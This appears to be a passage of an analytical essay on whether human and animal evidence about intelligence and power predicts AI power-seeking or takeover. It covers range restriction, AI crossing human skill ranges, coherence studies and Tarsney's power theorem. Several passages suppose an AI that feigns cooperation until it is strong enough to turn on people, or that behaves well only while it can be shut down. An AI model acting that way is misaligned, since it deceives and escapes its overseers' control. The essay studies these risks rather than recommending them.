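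Grace takes this argument furthest, suggesting that human-level intelligence without culture gets its owner "nearly nothing", perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. She also notes that the American project to build the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not expect an agent somewhat cleverer than a person to match what a whole society can do.

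Individual intelligence still matters, because other species with traditions have not built anything comparable. Chimpanzees learn from each other how to crack nuts and fish for termites, but their tools have hardly improved over time. People have to understand a technique well enough to copy and improve it. Steven Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more useful. If he is right, there may be no good way to say what share of human power comes from intelligence, since removing any one of the three would remove most of that power.

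The cultural account changes Russell's argument but does not defeat it. If people dominate gorillas because of what humanity knows and does together, a machine more intelligent than any one person would not automatically have the power over humanity that humans have over gorillas. It would also need access to shared knowledge and the means to use it. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's information and at coordinating with each other, but she doubts that people would give them the same rights and positions that humans have.

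### One dominant species

Many species are fairly intelligent, including the other great apes, elephants, dolphins, parrots and crows, but only humans have transformed the planet. Humans also differ from other animals in having skilled hands, full language, control of fire and cooperation among strangers. Because humans are the only case, nobody can tell which of these traits were necessary for that transformation.

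Extreme cases can also distort a correlation. Suppose a researcher scores 100 species on intelligence and power and finds no correlation between the two. Adding one species that is 10 standard deviations above average on both would raise the correlation from 0 to about 0.5. That would look like a general law, even though intelligence and power would still be uncorrelated among the other 100 species.

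The few partial comparisons available do not settle whether intelligence makes a species dominant. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made tools and controlled fire, but they died out about 40,000 years ago. Termites cooperate on a huge scale and match humans in biomass without much individual intelligence. Dolphins are intelligent but have no hands. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that has accumulated a great deal of knowledge can write books about why it dominates, so we have no such books from clever species that remained rare or died out.

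### Harm without a wish to dominate

The damage humans have done to other species is much better documented than its causes. The biomass of wild land mammals has fallen by about 85% since the extinctions of large animals began some 50,000 years ago, according to Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018). The estimate of the original biomass is very uncertain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* stresses, and researchers still argue about how many of the early extinctions were due to climate.

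The recent decline in wild mammals is clearer. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about as much in the 1850s as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute, the total weight of wild mammals has since fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans and their domesticated mammals has grown to 1.1 billion tonnes.

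People have mostly reduced or wiped out animal populations while pursuing something else. They hunted animals for meat, oil, fur or sport, and cleared forests to grow crops. Hunting, farming, mining and disease have all reduced gorilla populations. Even when people set out to exterminate a species, they usually had a practical reason. The Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators, because farmers blamed them for killing sheep.

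Human displacement of other species fits the part of instrumental convergence that concerns resources. People pursuing very different aims, from feeding a family to building a railway, took land and animals that other species needed. Taking these resources is much weaker evidence of a drive for power, since a farmer who clears a field wants the crop and may never think about the animals that lived there. Livestock farming comes closest to domination because it depends on controlling animals throughout their lives, but people do it for food and profit.

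Human goals can also change what happens to a weaker species. There were a few hundred mountain gorillas in the early 1980s. Since then, rangers have protected them from poachers, vets have treated the injured, and tourists have paid large sums to see them. By 2018 there were more than 1,000. The gorillas had no more control over their future than before, and their recovery depended on enough people wanting them to survive.

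## Whether differences among humans can tell us about superhuman AI

Most of the evidence on ability and power comes from comparing people with each other. If the differences in intelligence among people are small compared with how far AI might surpass them, we may learn little from this evidence about such an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they only deal with other people. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. The village idiot's brain has the same parts as Einstein's, so he thinks the two differ only by small adjustments to one design, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both much more. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein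 should be much higher on the line.

Brain size gives a rough idea of how the gap between chimpanzees and people compares with the differences among people. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, and people's brain sizes have an SD of about 10%. In proportional terms, a chimpanzee's brain is therefore roughly 12 SDs below the human average, much further than nearly any person's. But brain size correlates only weakly with IQ among people, so it is a poor measure of intelligence.

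Grace considers this objection to her own list of observations. If intelligence matters far more than other traits but people barely differ in it, they would differ in power mainly because of money, family and luck, even though a much more intelligent agent could easily overpower them all.

### What a narrow range does to a correlation

Range restriction can make a strong relation look weak. Suppose intelligence and power have a correlation of r across all minds, with both measured in SDs. Each extra SD of intelligence then brings r SDs of power on average, and other influences add scatter with a variance of 1 − r². People have only a fraction, u, of the full spread of intelligence. If the slope and the scatter are the same among people as elsewhere, the variance of power among people is r²u² + 1 − r². A correlation equals the slope times the spread of intelligence, divided by the spread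 of power, which gives

observed correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives an equivalent formula for employers who promote people by test score and can then observe the performance of only the people they promoted.

For example, if r is 0.8 and the spread of intelligence among people is a quarter of the spread across all minds (u = 0.25), the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.04), or about 0.63. The correlation among people would be about 0.32. Intelligence would account for 64% of the variation in power across all minds but only 10% among people.

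Real test scores can behave roughly this way. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses data on 668 people who took two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlated at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 out of 1600 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores was about half as wide and the correlation fell to 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

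The formula holds only if the relation follows a straight line and the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, reviewed what happens when these conditions fail and researchers use the formula to estimate the full population's correlation from a selected group. Researchers tend to underestimate the correlation if the relation is flatter at the extremes than in the middle. They can overestimate it if the relation is steeper there or if the scatter narrows. The errors are worst when the group is highly selected.

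Personnel researchers can sometimes check for such errors. One study that Dunbar and Linn describe used complete records from seven US Navy training schools, so the researcher could leave out the low scorers and see how well the formula recovered the true figure. Nobody can do this for minds in general, because there are no records of agents far more intelligent than people in every domain. Nobody selected humanity from a pool of possible minds whose spread could be measured, either, so any value of u is a guess.

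Extrapolating a straight line from humans to superhuman AI assumes an answer to the main point in dispute, which is whether the relationship between intelligence and power-seeking stays linear above the human level. Someone who fears AI may expect the line to steepen, because an agent that nobody can punish has much more to gain from seizing power, while a sceptic may expect it to flatten, because better planning eventually stops helping. Even within the human range, economists disagree about whether ability levels off among the best-paid men in the Nordic countries, despite having very large registers of data on them.

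### How wide the human range is

Grace replies that people are not nearly identical in how well they perform. IQ scores can't settle this, because they express only a person's rank. On a bell curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 400 has no clear meaning, since no population is large enough to include someone with that score.

Chess has a more useful scale, Elo, which rates players by their results against each other and so can include machines. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points as the opponent over many games. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a similar figure, with beginners at around 800 and the world champion at 2,800.

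Grace compares this with the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random. Guesses on an online forum put that gap at anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. The human range would be five times as wide as the gap by the lowest guess and about 70% as wide by the highest.

Performance can also exceed the human range. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the best chess AI has an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human player of all time, a lead of about 770 Elo points. Nearly three decades after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, that lead was less than half the width of the human range.

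Output also varies widely in other kinds of work. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, the physicist whom Terman's test had missed. The study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Programmers supposedly differ by a similar factor, though this is disputed. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while one scored 100. Most of these people were probably already well above average at their subject.

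But large differences in output do not require equally large differences in ability. Shockley suggested that research output depends on several skills multiplied together. Someone who was 50% better than a colleague at each of eight skills would produce about 26 times as much. Practice also probably accounts for much of the gap between a beginner at chess and a champion.

Yudkowsky's claim is about the design of brains and Grace's is about performance, so both could be right. AI Impacts explains that a single design can produce a wide range of performance because each generation acquires new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. People would therefore differ in intelligence even if it were extremely hard to improve on the best human brain. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine is easy to improve. AI Impacts'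 *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person years ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

One contributor to the forum discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that most human variation comes from damage of this kind. If so, comparing clever people with average people can't tell us what a better design would do, because both groups share one design and differ mostly in how many faults it has.

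An agent has to outdo its rivals to gain power, so its performance matters more than how its mind works. How far it can outdo them depends on the task. Grace notes that no machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and that AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. She expects more room for improvement in contests, where even a small advantage over an opponent is worth having. Politics, war and business are largely contests, so there may be a lot of room for improvement in the activities that decide who has power. But if both sides have AI systems, each may cancel out much of the other's advantage.

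### How quickly AI crosses the human range

If the range of human ability were tiny, we might expect AI to go from playing like a beginner to beating the champion almost at once. In the older cases AI Impacts (2020) studied, that progress usually took decades. The table also includes two recent cases from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Starting level | Later level | Time taken |
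|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of recognising photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | 39%, when experts scored 65% | Above the experts | About 1 year |
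| International Mathematical Olympiad | Silver medal | Gold medal | 1 year |

Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one or two years. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is one of their better examples because the problems are new each year and the organisers certified the result. In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants.

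Competitive programming has changed just as fast. At the 2025 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition, a Polish programmer narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the division for open-ended problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reports that its agent later beat 804 people to win another AtCoder contest of this kind. In the 2026 finals, which OpenAI sponsored, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the division for exact solutions and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

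Crossings seem to have become faster, but the table exaggerates the change because the recent cases start much closer to expert level. A fairer comparison starts each case at a middling level. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800. In programming, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the average contestant in early 2022. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university contest, while the best human team solved 11. The progress in programming took less than four years, about a tenth of the time it took in chess.

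This comparison is still selective. A list of completed crossings can't yet include one that began in 2022 and will take thirty years. Programming and mathematics also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. An earlier crossing, in image recognition, was also fast, taking only three years, although AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) also reports that it took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person.

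A short crossing time can mean that the human range is narrow or that progress is fast. Developers now spend far more on computing than chess programmers did, and a single general method improves many skills at once. So the recent cases don't prove Yudkowsky right about the width of the range, but they weaken the hope, based on the older cases, that people will have decades to watch AI systems of roughly human ability and learn how they treat power.

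### Copies, speed and numbers

Even a perfect measure of how well one mind thinks would miss much of what could make AI powerful. Ten thousand copies of a system get the same test score as one copy, but they can do far more work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that once AI matches the best human researchers, there might at first be the equivalent of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, whose collective capability would keep growing by many orders of magnitude. If their number grew tenfold each year, there would be 10 million after two years, more than the roughly nine million full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018.

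Speed would add to this. A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in about a week. Yudkowsky calculates that a person who is awake for 16 hours a day could in theory have 5,760 important insights a month if each took five minutes. Nobody comes close, which he takes as a sign of how inefficiently people use their brains. But faster thinking would not make crops grow or courts sit any sooner, so an AI that depended on them would often have to wait.

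A copy of an AI also starts with everything the original knows, whereas a surgeon needs years to train a successor. But copies don't automatically share what each learns afterwards. Margondai and colleagues note that models tend to lose older knowledge when developers train them on new material, so copies may have to exchange written notes, much as coworkers do.

These features make an AI system more like an organisation than a person, and firms are already superhuman at some tasks. A very able person who wants the power of an organisation has to persuade other people to join it and keep trusting its leader, as Swedish executives and politicians did. An AI system that ran as thousands of copies would have less need to recruit people, though it would still need computers that somebody owns. We can't learn how much this would matter by comparing people's test scores, because no person has ever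 had copies.

Greater numbers do not always make up for a lack of ability. Grace gives an example in which several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability might not help, while a single AI slightly better than the best of them could outdo the whole profession. Such an AI would make little difference on its own in work that many people can divide among themselves.

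Grace therefore thinks that the chance of a takeover depends partly on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She adds that only some of that thinking would serve the systems' own goals, and that people with AI tools would be harder to outdo than people without them.

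### Extrapolating in both directions

If people are too alike in intelligence for their differences to tell us about superhuman AI, sceptics can't take much comfort from the many clever people who have little power. The same objection applies to citing the success of clever people as a warning, because the findings that able people earn more and are more likely to run large companies come from the same narrow range of ability.

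Range restriction may make the relation between intelligence and income look weaker among humans than it is across all minds, which could support worries about AI. If humans had a quarter of the full spread in intelligence, Strenze's correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income would become about 0.63 across all minds. But the same correction applies to every other trait. It would change the correlation between ability and prejudice from -0.19 to -0.61, suggesting that very intelligent AI systems would be unusually free of prejudice. Few people would trust that prediction, because prejudice depends on upbringing and on much else that an AI may lack. The prediction about income deserves the same caution unless there is a separate reason to think that intelligence brings resources at every level.

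Range restriction also leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged, and the slope matters more than the correlation for extrapolation. Suppose an AI were 20 human SDs above the average person in intelligence, if such a distance can be defined. At a slope of 0.20, its income would be 4 SDs above average. About one person in 30,000 is that far above average on a bell curve, so roughly 250,000 people alive today would have at least that income. A straight line through the human data therefore predicts great wealth, but nothing like control of the world. To predict a takeover, one has to argue that the line gets steeper at higher intelligence, or that an AI's speed and ability to be copied change the relation altogether.

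Extrapolating people's motives gives an even less certain answer. Stanek and Ones's range for the correlation between ability and ambition ran from -0.16 to 0.29. At the low end, an AI 20 SDs above the human average in ability would be less ambitious than 99.9% of people, while at the high end it would be more ambitious than all but about 25 people alive.

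## Whether these cases are a guide to AI

A reference class is the set of known cases that a forecaster generalises from to predict a new one. For AI, the choice of class largely determines the forecast. Someone who thinks of an advanced AI system as a very clever person will expect it to do well and seldom try to rule anyone. Someone who thinks of it as a great power will expect it to expand where it can do so safely, and someone who thinks of it as a new species may expect it to crowd out weaker species without meaning to.

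To choose between these classes, we need to know which features of people, states and species produced their behaviour, and whether AI systems will share them. One such feature is coherence, or how well an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. Bostrom's paperclip maker is perfectly coherent, but most people act inconsistently, for example by starting a diet and then ordering dessert.

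### Are more intelligent agents more coherent?

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a small survey on this question in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). Unusually, it put people, other organisms, organisations and AI models on the same scales. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis.

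Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also seemed far less coherent to the raters than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman consistency, and he expects its failures to look more like industrial accidents. He also thinks incoherence would be less likely to surprise people because it would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it was strong enough to turn on people.

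He called the survey a pilot, and its weakest part is the coherence ranking. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question in different ways. Some comparisons were also hard to make sense of. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual, because organisations are made of people.

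The raters may have mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree seems to pursue water and light consistently, but it would not learn to pull a lever that released water. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but it will run the heating all day with a window open. Simple things look purposeful mainly because we see them in settings that suit them. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the related possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but people understand less of what crows do.

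Another problem is that the organisations are a selected sample. A firm that is neither clever nor well organised will probably fail before a survey volunteer has heard of it, so selection could produce a negative correlation between cleverness and good organisation, as it can between talent and connections among office-holders. The same could be true of famous people and well-known AI models. Selection is a less convincing explanation for the animals, since people have heard of plenty of creatures that are neither clever nor single-minded.

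The writer Gwern Branwen made the more basic objection that an agent does not need to be coherent to destroy a weaker one. People are much less consistent than amoebas, but they kill huge numbers of amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Similarly, the hunters, farmers and railway builders who displaced wild mammals followed no single plan, and many of them were working against each other.

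Gwern's examples show that incoherent agents can do great harm, but not that they would deliberately seize and keep control. A coup takes months of secret preparation, and conspirators who keep changing their minds will probably fail. So if AI systems stay incoherent, that is a better reason to doubt that they would carry out a patient, hidden plot than to doubt that they could displace people.

An agent can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rose from 10 to 100 while the fraction fell from 80% to 40%, effective capability would still rise from 8 to 40. We can't learn from his survey whether this happens, because he asked the raters to ignore how effectively each entity used its intelligence, which is part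 of the capability that matters for power.

### Measuring coherence in AI models

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. For numerical answers,

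error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 4. Its mean squared error is also 4, but its error-incoherence is 1. They compare the first kind of failure to pursuing a wrong goal and the second to an accident.

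The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

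Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones coherence stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

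Averaging several answers makes errors more coherent. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence (the share of its error that comes from variance) is 0.8. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. An AI acting in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

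*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post from 2026, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. It measures the share of a system's error that is random, regardless of how large the error is. A superhuman system that almost never failed could score close to 1 if its few mistakes were random, while a rock would score 0 because it always does the same thing. The critic also argues that most of the experiments found coherence unchanged or higher in larger models. When a small model fails because it lacks skill, its bias is not evidence that it has a different goal.

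One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In the current version of their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and the result on longer tasks their most robust finding. They also note that they could measure only tasks with a definite right answer, which leaves out open-ended and hidden goals.

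The models date from 2025, and developers have strong reasons to make later ones more consistent. A customer who wants an AI to run a project for a month will not pay for one that stops working toward the goal after a day. A commenter on the critical post made this argument and added that the industry already measures progress partly by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Competition could therefore make AI systems more coherent than evolution made people.

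Another commenter distinguished two meanings of coherence that the debate tends to confuse: how well an agent's behavior fits a single purpose, and how much work it can bring together for one project. Google probably fits a single purpose less well than it did with fewer than ten employees, since its parts now work toward different goals, but it can bring far more work together for any one project. The second kind of coherence matters more for how much power an agent can gain.

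### The case for learning from people

In 2022 Alexander Turner, whose theorem on power appeared in the first section, and Quintin Pope argued that AI researchers were neglecting their best evidence, which is humans. People are the only general intelligences whose values anyone has observed. Some people care about diamonds, dogs or strangers, so some process must produce such values in a learning brain, even if nobody fully understands it. An imaginary machine that maximises diamonds may have no counterpart in reality.

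Turner and Pope proposed that researchers study how people come to have values, not that they extrapolate from how people behave. Pope illustrated the difference with flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for much larger aircraft. An engineer who had only recorded the loads that birds carry would have wrongly concluded that aircraft could not lift a ton either.

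Most research on intelligence and power measures how traits go together in people more than it explains how they develop. A correlation of 0.05 between test scores and ambition doesn't explain how a child comes to want influence or to care about others. Turner and Pope's argument therefore supports using such correlations to forecast AI behavior less than it first seems to. It does support the modest conclusion that high intelligence can exist alongside concern for weaker beings. Some very intelligent people refuse to eat meat, for example, though animals could never force them to stop eating it.

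### The case that people are a special case

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that intelligent people are mostly not ruthless but denies that this tells us much about future AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), he asks how any system can do something very difficult, such as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would never achieve it, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

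One explanation for an AI system's ability is that it imitates people who already have that ability. Byrnes thinks today's large language models get nearly all their ability this way, by learning to predict human writing. They are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. The other explanation is what he calls consequentialism, in which a system has goals for the future and searches for actions that will achieve them. The search will use any means that works unless the system's goals rule it out. A programmer who tries to teach the system that lying is bad may teach it only that getting caught is bad.

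On this account, people are consequentialists too, but evolution also gave them social instincts, such as compassion and a wish for others' approval. According to Byrnes, nobody yet knows how to build a reliable equivalent into a machine. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests one reason AI systems would not develop such instincts by themselves. A person can guess how a stubbed toe feels to someone else by imagining stubbing their own. An AI has no toes and no humanlike nervous system, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it could become very good at predicting their pain without being bothered by it.

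If Byrnes is right, the records of gifted children and chief executives show only what intelligence does in agents that already have social instincts. People with psychopathic traits come closer to lacking those instincts, and they are, if anything, slightly less intelligent than average. But they still have human bodies, needs and upbringings, and they live among people who can punish them.

His warning depends on his expectation that imitating people will stop producing progress in AI, because a system that only copies people can't go far beyond what they have already worked out. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He doubts that today's models could progress as humanity did, inventing writing, science and industry with no outside help. He thinks any system that did would have to select its ideas by their results,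 and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the system had learned from imitating people.

Commenters replied that developers already train language models partly by rewarding results. A system that starts out imitating people might keep humanlike goals as this training makes it more capable. Byrnes doubts this, but nobody has built a superintelligence by either route. For now, evidence from humans is probably a better guide to systems that learned mainly from human writing than to ones that learn mainly by trial and error.

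### Motive and constraint

Able people may refrain from dominating others because they don't want to or because something stops them. A general who never attempts a coup may be loyal to the constitution, or may expect the other generals to shoot him if he tried. His conduct is the same in both cases, but if he is loyal, we need to know whether an AI would have similar values, and if he is afraid, we need to know whether it would have anything to fear.

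| Constraint | Effect on people | Would it apply to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | Nobody is much stronger than a few others acting together | Yes, while rivals have similar systems that don't side with it |
| Law | Police and courts can take away money, freedom or office | Partly, since prison means nothing to it, but its developer can shut it down or retrain it |
| Retaliation | Victims and their allies can hit back | Only if people can still reach something it needs |
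| Death | Even a successful tyrant has only a few decades | Less clearly, since copies can outlast any one machine, but developers often replace old models |

Some evidence about people comes from situations where these constraints are weaker. In cooperation experiments, not all players turned selfish when they could not expect retaliation, so fear is not the only reason people behave well. But about a third of presidents who reached their term limits tried to stay, even though courts, voters and soldiers might have stopped them. We can't tell how many more would have tried if success had been certain.

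People also have great power over young children and animals. Most parents use that power to look after their children, who could do little to resist them. Farmers feed and shelter their animals too, but mostly to sell them. The same person can care deeply about a child and hardly at all about a pig. When the weaker side can't retaliate, its treatment depends largely on what the stronger side cares about.

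Restraint in capable people is a reason to expect restraint from an AI only if the AI shares their motives or faces equally strong constraints. Greater capability could weaken the constraints without changing the motives. An AI that behaves well while people can switch it off may do so because it has good values or because it is cautious, and people could mistake one reason for the other until they could no longer switch it off.

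### What changes near absolute power

Tarsney gives a mathematical reason to treat very powerful agents differently. He asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals except that it had some and chose whatever best served them. To represent this ignorance, he draws the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome over another. He measures power by the range of outcomes the agent can bring about and how probable it can make them.

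If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying alive usually offers everything that being dead does and more, since a living agent can generally get the same results by doing nothing.

The prediction can fail when a choice opens some options and closes others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice like this one, with four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in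 six. The table shows the chance that the agent gets an outcome it wants.

| Position | Agent happy with three of the four outcomes | Agent happy with only one |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome | 100% | 33% |
| Can raise one outcome to a half | 83% | 50% |
| Absolute power | 100% | 100% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. We can't say which position an agent would seek without knowing which kind it is. For both kinds, absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

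How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how much power it already has. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing it wants. If the hard-to-please agent can already raise the chance of one outcome to 50%, it should try for absolute power only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it can only rule out one outcome, a chance above 33% is enough. The easy-to-please agent has no reason to take any risk if it can already rule out the one bad outcome. So even here, convergence does not mean every agent will attempt a takeover.

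Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like ours. In our world even the most powerful people have many rivals, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up a quiet private life. No person has ever had a good chance of controlling the whole future, so studies of people can't show how they would respond to such a chance. Their modest interest in power may be what we should expect from agents for whom a little more power brings modest benefits and real drawbacks.

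The result is still far from showing that AI will try to disempower people. Real AI systems will not have random goals, since developers choose how to train them, and a system could have an aversion to seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

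### How far human restraint should shift a forecast

A Bayesian calculation shows why a well-established fact about people can still be weak evidence about AI. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there are two hypotheses:

- **Restraint:** capable agents do not generally seek domination, even when they could achieve it.
- **Convergence:** capable agents generally do seek domination once they could achieve it, and a capable AI would too.

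The observation is that most able people do not seek domination. The restraint hypothesis makes this very likely, say 0.95. But the convergence hypothesis makes it likely too, because few people could ever achieve domination and many have scruples that an AI might lack. Suppose its probability is then 0.8. The observation multiplies the odds in favour of restraint by

0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.2.

Someone who initially gave convergence a probability of 50% would now lower it to about 46%, and someone who started at 20% would lower it to about 17%. Better surveys of able people would make us surer of the observation but would hardly increase its effect on these probabilities, because both hypotheses already predict it.

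The opposite finding, that most able people seek domination, would have been much stronger evidence. Its probability would be 0.2 if convergence were true and 0.05 if it were false, so it would shift the odds towards convergence by a factor of four. Someone who started at 50% would move to 80%. That would have been quite alarming, so it is mildly reassuring that the human record does not show it.

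Multiplying the factor of 1.2 once for each study would be a mistake, because the findings may not be independent. Five independent observations of this strength would shift the odds by a factor of about 2.4. But low dominance scores, gifted people's interest in research and their low rates of violence may all reflect the same social instincts and fear of punishment. If an AI lacked both, none of these findings would be relevant to it.

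A reader can reasonably choose other numbers. Someone who thinks scruples and constraints explain little of people's restraint might put the second probability at 0.4, which would make the factor about 2.4. This disagreement is more about why able people behave as they do than about how they behave.
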